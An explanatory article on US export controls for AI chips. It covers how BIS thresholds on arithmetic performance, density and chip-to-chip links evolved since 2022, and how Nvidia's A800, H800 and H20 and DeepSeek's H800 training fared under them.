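# Choosing hardware parameters for AI chip export controls as bottlenecks shift

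## How chip export rules work and what limits an AI chip

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Officials choose a technical property, such as how fast a chip does arithmetic or reads its memory, set a limit on it, and require exporters to get government permission for chips that exceed the limit. They have changed the property several times, as manufacturers redesigned their chips to fit under the limits and as running finished AI models, not just building them, came to matter more. Whether a given limit makes sense depends partly on law and partly on engineering.

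### Who writes the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office in the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its authority and exempts it from the usual duty to publish a proposal and hear comments before a rule takes effect, so it can act quickly. Parts of the first chip rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect on October 7, 2022, six days before the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the rule.

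The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules, but other parts of the government can write them. Its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes its latest chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's security advisers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives each kind of controlled good a short code in its Commerce Control List. The October 2022 rule created the code 3A090 for high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprinted the whole 3A090 entry as it stood in February 2025, with three paragraphs. 3A090.a covers the most capable chips, and 3A090.b covers a band of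 less capable ones. Both use total processing performance (TPP), which is arithmetic speed weighted by the length of the numbers, and TPP per unit of chip area. 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that manufacturers place beside a processor to supply data very fast. The entry applies regardless of brand or product type, so graphics processors, chips that cloud companies design for their own AI work and reprogrammable chips are all covered if their performance figures are high enough.

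### License requirements and license review policies

A license requirement prohibits sending an item to a destination without government permission. A license review policy is the standard officials use to judge license applications. The two are in different paragraphs of the regulations, and BIS can change one without changing the other.

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license to export 3A090 chips to China. Most applications faced a presumption of denial, meaning that officials start from the assumption that they will refuse. In January 2026 BIS kept the license requirement but changed how it reviews some applications. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case review, provided the exporter meets a set of conditions.

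The difference is easy to miss in news coverage because both kinds of rule contain numerical thresholds. A chip just below a license requirement threshold can be exported to China without a license from BIS, unless the buyer or use is restricted for another reason. Officials must still review a license application for a chip just below a review ceiling, and they may refuse it or approve it with conditions. A manufacturer that designs a chip to fit under a requirement threshold can therefore be almost certain that it can export the chip, while fitting under a review ceiling only improves its chances of getting a license.

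Whether a chip needs an export license also depends on its destination and on who owns the buyer. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated a rule in force since November 2023: controlled chips need a license if they go to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever that company operates. A Chinese firm's European subsidiary therefore faces the same requirement as its parent. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), the rule of November 2026 restored older license requirements for three groups of countries, including D:5. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil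 and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Certain license exceptions let exporters ship some listed chips without a license if they meet stated conditions.

For most of this history, the rules covered only the movement of physical chips. Since 2009, BIS had held that renting out computing power is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies barred from buying certain chips could therefore legally rent time on them in foreign data centers. The November 2026 rule limited such rentals.

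### Requirements by private letter

BIS can also bypass the published list by writing to a single company that certain sales carry an unacceptable risk. The company then needs a license for those sales. Lawyers call these "is informed" letters. Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* (2025), another law firm's alert, describes growing use of such letters and concludes that BIS probably chose one in April 2025 to act quickly and prevent stockpiling. That month, Nvidia and its rival AMD announced that they needed licenses for chips that had not required them under the published thresholds, including Nvidia's H20, which was designed for the Chinese market to fit the rules at the time. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), Nvidia said the government's stated concern was use in, or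 diversion to, a Chinese supercomputer.

According to HSF Kramer's *Chipmakers confirm new US export licensing approach consistent with US-China framework agreement*, the legal basis was section 744.23(b) of the regulations, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict a particular manufacturer by private letter. For several other kinds of notice, BIS's *§ 744.1 General provisions* even stop goods already in transit until the exporter has a license. Letters are faster than published rules, but they bind only their recipients, and outsiders depend on what those companies choose to disclose. A published rule gives all manufacturers the same definition to design around and lets critics examine the text.

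### The four resources of an AI chip

Modern AI models consist mostly of very large tables of numbers, and running or building a model means multiplying such tables together. The basic step, called a multiply-accumulate, multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Four properties of a chip largely determine how fast it can perform these steps on a real model.

Arithmetic speed is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, usually in the trillions. It depends on how many bits each number uses. Shorter numbers are less exact, but a 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs smaller circuits, so a chip can process more of them at once. Since 2017, Nvidia has put dedicated matrix-multiplying units called Tensor Cores into its data center chips. Each first-generation Tensor Core performed 64 multiply-accumulates per clock cycle.

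Memory bandwidth is the rate at which the chip reads and writes its attached memory. The arithmetic circuits hold very little data, so nearly everything they work on has to come from memory chips outside the processor. Memory capacity is how much data those memory chips hold. If a model does not fit, its owner must split it over several chips or choose a smaller model. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters whenever one chip is too small or too slow for the job, as with the largest models.

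Before an exporter can use the January 2026 review policy, an independent laboratory must confirm the same four performance figures: TPP, "total DRAM bandwidth" (DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory and includes HBM), the memory capacity in the chip's package, and interconnect bandwidth. For years, BIS's thresholds for finished chips covered only some of these figures. Which ones they covered mattered a good deal because different kinds of AI work strain different parts of the chip.

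### Training, prefill and decode

Training computes a model's parameters, the numbers in its tables, from data. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the chips repeatedly process many tokens at once, compare the model's predictions with the real text and adjust the parameters. This work is mostly multiplying large matrices, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast training runs. Developers of large models split the work across thousands of chips, which must keep combining their results, so training also depends heavily on the links between chips.

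Inference is running a trained model to produce output, and it has two stages with different hardware needs. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt at once, so it can fetch a block of parameters from memory and apply it to every token before fetching the next block. Prefill therefore requires a lot of arithmetic, as training does.

During decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. For every token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory again. It must also read the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for all the earlier tokens in the conversation and grows as the conversation does. The chip does only a little arithmetic with each number it reads, so decode depends mainly on memory bandwidth. It also depends on memory capacity, because the parameters and the caches of all current users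 have to fit.

### The roofline model

A simple formula makes these differences exact. Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published it in 2009 as the roofline model, named after the shape of its graph. It needs one new quantity, arithmetic intensity, the number of operations that a task performs for each byte it moves from memory. Then:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

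Nvidia's A100, a data center chip from 2020, can perform about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the version with more memory reads it at about 2 terabytes (2 trillion bytes) per second. The ratio is 156 operations per byte. Faster memory would not speed up a task with a higher intensity than that, because the arithmetic circuits are already busy. At lower intensities, the circuits are idle part of the time, so faster arithmetic would not help.

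Training is above the A100's break-even point. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations. At two bytes per number, reading both matrices once and writing the result moves about 101 million bytes. The intensity is around 1,365 operations per byte, nearly nine times the break-even point. The arithmetic takes at least 0.44 milliseconds and the memory traffic 0.05.

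Suppose the same chip serves one user with a model of 30 billion parameters. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 60 gigabytes, which fits in the larger A100's 80 gigabytes of memory. Producing one token takes about 60 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and requires reading all 60 billion bytes, so the intensity is 1 operation per byte. At that intensity, the formula gives a limit of 2 trillion operations per second, well under 1 percent of the chip's peak. Reading the parameters takes 30 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes about 0.2 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 33 tokens per second, however fast the arithmetic circuits are. In prefill on the same model, arithmetic is the limit. A prompt of 2,000 tokens needs about 120 trillion operations, which take 380 milliseconds, while reading the parameters still takes roughly 30 milliseconds.

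Companies that serve many customers narrow the gap by batching. If a chip produces the next token for 20 users together, it reads the parameters once and uses them 20 times. Without the caches, a batch size of about 156 would bring the A100 to its break-even point. But each user has a separate cache, which the chip must read for that user alone. If each conversation in the example has a cache of 1 gigabyte, 20 of them fill the memory that the parameters leave free, so the batch cannot grow any larger. Each step then moves 80 gigabytes and takes 40 milliseconds. The chip delivers 500 tokens per second in total, up from 33, but its intensity is only 15, so bandwidth still limits its speed.

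A regulator who limits only arithmetic speed or only memory bandwidth is choosing, perhaps unintentionally, which kind of AI work to slow down. Halving the A100's arithmetic speed would double the time needed for the large matrix multiplication, but the single user would still get 33 tokens per second. If its memory bandwidth were halved instead, the user's rate would drop to about 17 tokens per second, while the matrix multiplication would run as fast as before.

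The break-even point has also been rising. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues measured two decades of Nvidia's data center chips in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). They found that 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took 3.29 to 3.41 years to double. At those rates, arithmetic speed grows roughly 127-fold in ten years and memory bandwidth about 8-fold. A task therefore needs more arithmetic per byte to keep a newer chip busy, so memory limits a growing range of work.

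The roofline gives an upper limit on speed, and real programs fall short of it. This form of it also leaves out the links between chips. Users can change the intensity themselves. For example, storing the 30 billion parameters in one byte each instead of two would double the single user's ceiling to about 67 tokens per second on the same chip, though the answers might get worse.

### Four tests for a parameter

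Export officials cannot see how a chip will be used after it leaves the country, so any parameter in a rule is a proxy for a use they fear. Four questions help in judging how good a proxy it is.

A hardware parameter that predicts training speed well may be a poor predictor of performance in other uses that worry the government. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security named military decision-making, autonomous military systems, the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and mass surveillance. Some of these uses involve work that is not AI in the present sense, such as simulating a nuclear explosion. Others involve inference, such as live analysis of surveillance data. By November 2026 the bureau's concern explicitly covered computing power for "training or running" advanced models, with cyber-espionage and weapons development among the dangers (*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced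 Semiconductors*, 2026).

An export rule is easier to avoid when a manufacturer can redesign a chip to comply without removing much that customers value. That loss matters more than the engineering cost of the redesign. If buyers mainly want decode (generating output tokens), a manufacturer can cut arithmetic speed to comply and give up little that they would pay for. A rule that covers only chips exceeding two limits at once is also easier to avoid, because lowering either number is enough, and the manufacturer will naturally lower the one its customers need less.

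A control parameter should be measurable. Tokens per second on a typical model might be the best measure of a chip's usefulness, but it changes with the model, the software and the batch size. TPP avoids this problem by using a theoretical maximum, which BIS takes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its own literature. Memory bandwidth is also a fixed property of the hardware. To stop designers from relabeling memory traffic, BIS requires them to count any traffic with memory chips that they leave out of interconnect bandwidth in total DRAM bandwidth. The January 2026 policy also requires a US laboratory with no stake in the sale to confirm the figures, instead of relying on the exporter's word, and the laboratory may test a sample from each batch.

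A limit low enough to stop data center chips may also stop gaming graphics cards, which do the same kind of arithmetic. In 3A090, BIS exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centers, unless their TPP is very high. This protects sales to gamers, but it depends partly on how a chip is marketed, and a buyer can put a gaming card in a server rack. Memory distinguishes gaming cards from data center chips more clearly in some respects, since desktop cards generally use a cheaper and slower type than HBM. A parameter that separates the products now may still fail later, when ordinary devices reach the speeds that only data centers have today.

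## October 2022: limiting chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links

The first version of 3A090 measured two things at once. Under the rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued in October 2022, exporters needed a 3A090 license to send a chip to China only if the chip met both of these conditions:

- Its arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations, came to 4,800 or more.
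- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and all its inputs and outputs together.

BIS later refined the first measure and renamed it total processing performance (TPP). Ordinary AI chips score the same under both versions. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or with 600 trillion 8-bit ones. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the exporter must use the highest product of speed and bit length. The extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros in tables does not count. Analog circuits have no bit length, so exporters multiply their speed by 8.

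Nvidia's A100 barely met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which multiplied by 16 gives 4,992, and its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The match was deliberate. In late August 2022, Nvidia disclosed that the government had ordered it by letter to get licenses for the A100, the newer H100, and any future chip that roughly equaled the A100 in both peak arithmetic and chip-to-chip speed.

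### What counted as a link

The transfer rate covered traffic "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories". Ordinary DRAM and HBM are both volatile, meaning they lose their contents when the power goes off, so exporters did not count traffic between a processor and its HBM.

Because the second condition excluded memory traffic, it measured communication between chips, and memory bandwidth played no part in the test. The larger A100 reads its memory at about 2,000 gigabytes per second, more than three times the link threshold. If memory traffic had counted, a chip like that would have met the second condition however slowly it communicated with other processors.

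The condition also applied to chips "programmable to have" the listed rate, so a manufacturer that lowered the rate to comply had to do so permanently, not through a software setting that customers could reverse.

Companies had trouble with both measurements. Some asked how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs, and one pointed out that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation". In its reply a year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed that the arithmetic figure was ambiguous and rewrote the definition.

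### Why link speed looked like a good test

The engineering case for a link threshold rests on how developers split training across many chips. In data parallelism, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different text, and average their corrections after every step. In tensor parallelism, several chips split each matrix, so each chip computes part of every layer, and they must combine their results before the next layer can begin. Because the chips exchange data so often, developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server, where the links are fastest.

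By a rough calculation, slowing the links between chips from 450 to 200 gigabytes per second each way can make a layer of a model take 25 percent longer. This assumes that eight chips share a layer with 805 million parameters, that the model represents each token as 8,192 numbers, and that the chips sit idle while they wait for data. For each token, each chip performs about 200 million operations, which take 0.50 microseconds at a realistic 400 trillion operations per second. Each chip also sends about 57 kilobytes to its neighbors, if the numbers are 16 bits long and the chips combine their results by a standard method. Sending that data takes 0.13 microseconds over the faster link and 0.29 microseconds over the slower one, so the total time rises from 0.63 to 0.79 microseconds.

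If they can do other useful arithmetic during the transfer, the slower link adds no time, because the transfer still takes less time than the arithmetic (0.29 versus 0.50). Whether a link threshold slows training therefore depends a good deal on how well programmers can overlap transfers with arithmetic.

Requiring both fast arithmetic and fast links also excluded products that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not want to restrict. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, released that month, scores about 5,285 on the arithmetic measure, above the threshold. But the rule did not cover it, because it has no dedicated links to other chips and communicates through an ordinary slot in the computer at about 64 gigabytes per second. Chips in network switches have very fast links but do little arithmetic. BIS later confirmed that it had not meant the 2022 controls to cover telecommunications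 equipment.

### The A800 and the H800

This selectivity made the control easy to avoid. A chip with links below 600 gigabytes per second was outside 3A090 whatever its arithmetic speed, so a manufacturer could keep making the arithmetic faster indefinitely. BIS could have controlled chips that met either threshold, as it did in a much weaker control in the same rule, aimed mainly at Iran, Syria and North Korea. That control covered chips that reached either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second, so slowing the links alone would not exempt a modern AI chip.

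In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower NVLink (Nvidia's direct chip-to-chip connection). By March 2023, it had followed with the H800, a similar version of the H100. The table gives the figures for the server versions with 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Arithmetic × bit length | NVLink, both directions (gigabytes per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Met both conditions? |
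|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | No |

The H800's arithmetic speed was more than three times the threshold, but it needed no 3A090 license because its total transfer rate was only about 528 gigabytes per second, including up to 128 from its ordinary connection to the host computer. A customer's measurements support the arithmetic figure. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's H800s sustained 432 trillion operations per second in training, or 43.73 percent of the 16-bit peak. That puts the peak at about 988 trillion, the same as an H100's.

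According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit arithmetic to comply with the regulations. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, which AI models hardly use. The cut did not affect the 3A090 score, but a separate part of the October 2022 rule defined supercomputers partly by their 64-bit speed.

For AI buyers, the loss was almost entirely in the links between chips. Work that fit on one chip ran as fast as before. That included decode for any model small enough to fit in 80 gigabytes, because Nvidia left the memory bandwidth unchanged. The control could only slow jobs that needed many chips, most obviously large-scale training.

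### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

The best-documented test of the idea came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) puts the full training run at 2.788 million chip-hours, with the main phase taking less than two months. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed comparably to leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o.

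V3's design requires a lot of communication between chips. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. A typical layer has 256 experts, which DeepSeek spread over 64 chips in eight servers. Each token uses eight of those experts, plus one shared by all tokens. In each such layer, chips must send the token's data to the chips that hold its experts and then get the results back.

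This traffic used NVLink inside a server. Between servers it used InfiniBand, a fast networking system, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip in each direction. DeepSeek found that communication took about as long as computation, so chips that simply alternated between the two would have spent about half their time waiting.

DeepSeek's main solution was to compute and communicate at the same time, using a scheduling method it named DualPipe. Training has a forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and a backward pass, which works out how to correct the parameters. DualPipe pairs forward work on one batch of text with backward work on another and splits both into short stages, so that one can compute while the other's data is in transit. Nearly all the communication between experts therefore took place during computation.

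DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters in memory, but this used little extra memory per chip because DeepSeek had spread the experts across so many chips. Later work showed that a simpler schedule didn't need the second copy, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025).

DeepSeek also reduced the amount of data that had to travel between servers. If a token's eight experts were in eight different servers, its data would have to cross the network eight times. DeepSeek changed the model's selection rule so that each token's experts were in at most four servers. The data crosses the network once for each server, and NVLink then passes copies to the right chips inside it. This halves the maximum number of crossings, but a token can no longer use any combination of the 256 experts. DeepSeek also sent the outgoing data as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit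 ones. The returning results stayed at 16 bits for accuracy, so round-trip traffic fell by about a quarter.

DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 blocks of arithmetic circuits, or 15 percent, to managing this traffic. Its engineers wrote custom low-level code to keep the number that low. The matrix-multiplying units in those 20 blocks sat almost idle, so the engineers asked chip makers to build separate hardware for moving data.

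DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the H800's limited NVLink bandwidth. Without tensor parallelism, each chip has to hold more of the model's data, so the team had to save memory in other ways. For example, it stored some intermediate results as 8-bit numbers and discarded others, recomputing them when needed.

### Did the slower links matter?

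Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek call the cut in NVLink bandwidth significant and list the design choices it forced on them. Few companies have engineers who can rewrite communication code at this level, and those engineers could have been working on something else. The schedule also left the chips idle for about 2.1 seconds of a 19.9-second training step because of gaps in the pipeline, the arrangement that passes work from one group of layers to the next.

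DeepSeek still trained the model quickly and at a modest cost. Much of the engineering work also won't need repeating, because DeepSeek published its communication code and the next company with H800s does not have to write its own.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abandoned this approach in October 2023, well before V3 appeared. It wrote then that some chips outside the 2022 control could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside it. The passage named no chips, but the H800 fits the description. The new rule dropped the link threshold, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, and relied on total processing performance (TPP) and TPP per unit of chip area.

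V3 falls short of proving that BIS was right to drop the limit on link speed, because DeepSeek's worst bottleneck was the network between servers, which the 2022 rule had not slowed. Zhao and colleagues present the eight network cards in each server, one per chip, as compensation for the slower NVLink. But Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server has the same number of cards for this purpose, at the same speed. A company training V3 on H100s would have faced much the same delays between servers, and would probably have wanted DualPipe and the four-server limit too. It would also have had to use part of each chip to move data, so the 15 percent does not measure how much capacity DeepSeek lost to the export rule.

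DeepSeek's figures suggest that NVLink had capacity to spare. In practice it carried 160 gigabytes per second each way on the H800, 3.2 times as much as InfiniBand. DeepSeek calculated that a token could use an average of 3.2 experts per server before NVLink became slower than InfiniBand. V3 uses eight experts per token, or two per server when they are spread evenly over four servers. For this part of the work, an H100's faster NVLink would have been idle more of the time.

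DeepSeek mainly lost the option of tensor parallelism, and it is hard to say how much that mattered without a run of the same model on H100s for comparison. DeepSeek's utilization figure of 43.73 percent cannot replace that comparison, because it measures the speed achieved against the chip's 16-bit peak, while DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high.

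DeepSeek was free to choose an architecture that suited its hardware. A team training a conventional model, in which every token uses all the parameters, would have more reason to use tensor parallelism, so the NVLink cut might hurt it more.

It is also unclear how well DeepSeek's overlap method would work at larger scale. DeepSeek argues that it will keep working for larger models as long as communication does not grow faster than computation. That is plausible, but DeepSeek's cluster had only 2,048 chips, while the largest companies were already using tens or hundreds of thousands. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept them to just over two thousand. By their account, DeepSeek was held back by restrictions on how many chips it could deploy, which better scheduling could not fix.

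I think the rule largely failed for the H800. Cutting NVLink bandwidth by more than half took away one useful technique and made engineers work harder, but the chip kept all its arithmetic speed, which was harder to replace. A much lower link threshold might have done more damage, since it could have restricted the connection a chip uses for traffic between servers. It would also have covered many more ordinary products, because gaming cards use the same kind of connection.

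The other half of the original reasoning, that slow links would hurt training but leave most other work unaffected, also holds less well now, because large mixture-of-experts models need fast links to run as well as to train. DeepSeek served V3's decode stage on groups of at least 320 chips, with one expert on each. Zhao and colleagues calculated the maximum speed of such a system if communication were the only limit. Each chip handles 32 tokens at a time, and each token's data, about 7,000 numbers, goes out to nine experts at one byte per number and comes back at two. Over a 50-gigabyte-per-second network, each exchange takes about 121 microseconds. Each of the model's 61 layers takes as long as two exchanges, so a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds, and a user gets at most 67 tokens per second.

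The same calculation for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips with links of 900 gigabytes per second each way, raised the ceiling to about 1,200 tokens per second. Both ceilings are theoretical, and long conversations would lower them. Still, a company serving such models could gain a lot from links far above the old threshold of 600 gigabytes per second. By April 2025, when BIS brought interconnect speed back in a bandwidth-based license requirement, there was a case for limiting it that had little to do with training.

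## October 2023: total processing performance and performance density

In a rule released on October 17, 2023, a year after its first chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed link speed from 3A090 and began to judge chips only by their arithmetic performance. The new version uses total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, which is TPP per unit of chip area. Nvidia soon designed a chip for China, the H20, that falls under the limits on both.

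### Why BIS stopped measuring links

BIS did not explicitly say why it dropped the link threshold, but its explanation of the rule suggests two reasons. The first is the problem of chips like the H800. Nvidia had designed its chips for China around the link parameter, as CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out. Without the link condition, the A800 and H800 needed licenses. So did Intel's Gaudi 2 and Gaudi 3 and AMD's MI250X and MI300, according to *Wafer Wars*, an article in the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis.

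The second reason is simplicity. To answer companies' questions about the 2022 figures, BIS discussed writing a practical manual with its technical advisory committee, but decided a simpler definition would be better.

When one company asked for a clearer definition of the link rate, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that it "retains this parameter in the revised ECCN 3A090". But the revised text of 3A090 does not contain the parameter. The link rate remains only in the much weaker control aimed mainly at Iran, Syria and North Korea.

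BIS was still interested in links, and in the same document it asked for proposals to exempt chips whose hardware would keep them out of very large clusters. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely, but data could enter or leave the group at no more than 1 gigabyte per second. By comparison, each of DeepSeek's H800s had 50 gigabytes per second for traffic between servers. A limit like this would cap the size of the group instead of the speed of each chip, so a company could still train small and medium-sized models at full speed.

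### How to calculate the two numbers

The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations. An exporter can usually calculate total processing performance by multiplying the data sheet's figure for operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length.

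The bit length in the formula is that of the longer of the two numbers the chip multiplies, regardless of the length of the running total. It is therefore 8 for a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the results to a 32-bit total, and 16 for a chip that multiplies a 4-bit number by a 16-bit one.

Performance density has a simpler formula:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

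A die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it, and one chip package can contain several. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. CSET explains that manufacturers generally use these transistors in processes of 16 nanometers or below. Because dies with older, flat transistors do not count, a manufacturer cannot lower a chip's performance density by attaching a large, cheap die from an old production line.

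At a briefing in November 2023, a Commerce Department official clarified that the die area used to calculate performance density includes caches, the small, fast memories on the logic die, but not separate stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If HBM counted, a manufacturer could lower a chip's calculated performance density by adding more memory.

Exporters have to calculate both numbers at the highest level of integration, up to a whole circuit board. Four small chips on one board therefore count as one large chip.

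### The tiers of 3A090

The more restrictive tier, 3A090.a, covers chips that meet either of these conditions:

- TPP of 4,800 or more.
- TPP of 1,600 or more and performance density of 5.92 or more.

The second tier, 3A090.b, covers less powerful chips that meet either of these:

- TPP of at least 2,400 but less than 4,800, and performance density of at least 1.6 but less than 5.92.
- TPP of 1,600 or more, and performance density of at least 3.2 but less than 5.92.

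Exporters need a license to sell data center chips in 3A090.a to China, and BIS presumes it will deny the license. Data center chips in 3A090.b can qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to review the sale and can refuse it. Sales to military users do not qualify. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year, but CSET noted that nobody outside the government knew what standard the reviewers would apply.

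The rules are looser for chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. If their TPP is below 4,800, they are outside 3A090 whatever their density. At 4,800 or above, they can use the notification procedure. According to CSET, officials and lawyers judge whether a chip is designed or marketed for data centers by looking for features that only a data center needs, such as a socket for high-speed connections, and by checking the manufacturer's press releases and data sheets.

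It is easier to see how the tiers work by asking which data center chips remain free of 3A090. There are three possibilities:

| TPP | Performance density must be | Smallest die area that complies at the bottom of the range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Anything | No minimum |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | Below 3.2 | Just over 500 square millimeters |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | Below 1.6 | Just over 1,500 square millimeters |

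The last row is hard to use. Standard chip-making machines cannot print a die much larger than 860 square millimeters, so a chip in that range needs at least two very large dies for half the performance of an A100. In practice, a single-die chip is limited to a TPP just under 2,400.

### Four chips under the new limits

The following table applies the formulas to the A100, the H800, the RTX 4090 gaming card and the H20.

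| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (square millimeters) | Performance density | Status for export to China in late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | License, presumption of denial |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | License, presumption of denial |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | Notification |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | Outside 3A090 |

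The A100 is only slightly above both limits in 3A090.a, with a TPP 4 percent over 4,800 and a density 2 percent over 5.92. In effect, the density limit covers smaller chips with at least about as much performance per unit of die area as an A100. The H800's TPP and density are both more than three times the limits, and its slower links no longer exempt it.

The RTX 4090 meets the 3A090.a performance thresholds, but it is a gaming card, so the notification procedure applies. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090D, which has 14,592 general-purpose arithmetic cores instead of 16,384, a cut of 11 percent. That brings the TPP down to about 4,700, close to the limit of 4,800, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon' or H20*. The 4090D's density is still about 7.7, so it would need a license if Nvidia marketed it for data centers. As a gaming card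 with a TPP under the limit, it needs neither a license nor a notification.

The H20 required much deeper cuts. It uses the same kind of die as the H100 and H800, but Nvidia disabled enough of it to leave only 15 percent of the H800's arithmetic speed. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3 percent below 2,400, and its density of 2.91 is about 9 percent below the limit of 3.2. A smaller die with the same speed would have reached the density limit at 740 square millimeters.

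Nvidia prepared two other data center chips at about the same time. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,912 and a density of 3.14, also just under 3.2. The L2's TPP, about 1,544, is low enough that its density of more than 5 does not matter. All three chips are close to a boundary in the rule, and Nvidia very likely chose their speeds for that reason.

Since BIS no longer used link speed as a criterion, Nvidia could also restore it. The H20 exchanges data with other chips over NVLink at 900 gigabytes per second, as fast as the H100 and more than twice as fast as the H800.

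### What the density limit prevents

Manufacturers could easily avoid the TPP limit alone by making smaller chips. Suppose a manufacturer divides the A100's circuits among three dies of about 275 square millimeters and sells each as a separate chip. Each has a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but a buyer who connects three of them has the arithmetic speed of an A100. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it added performance density to prevent this workaround. Each small chip still has a density of 6.04, because dividing a chip reduces its speed and area by the same factor. All three therefore fall under 3A090.a.

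*All In* (2023), an analysis of the rule by the research firm Rhodium Group, likewise describes the aim as discouraging companies from combining small chips to match the power of a restricted one. Buyers can still combine chips that comply, but the density limit increases the amount of silicon they need. It takes 6.7 H20s to match the peak arithmetic of one H800. To deliver the H800's TPP of 15,824, chips with a density below 3.2 require at least 4,945 square millimeters of advanced silicon, six times the area of the H800's die. Buyers also need more servers, electricity and network equipment.

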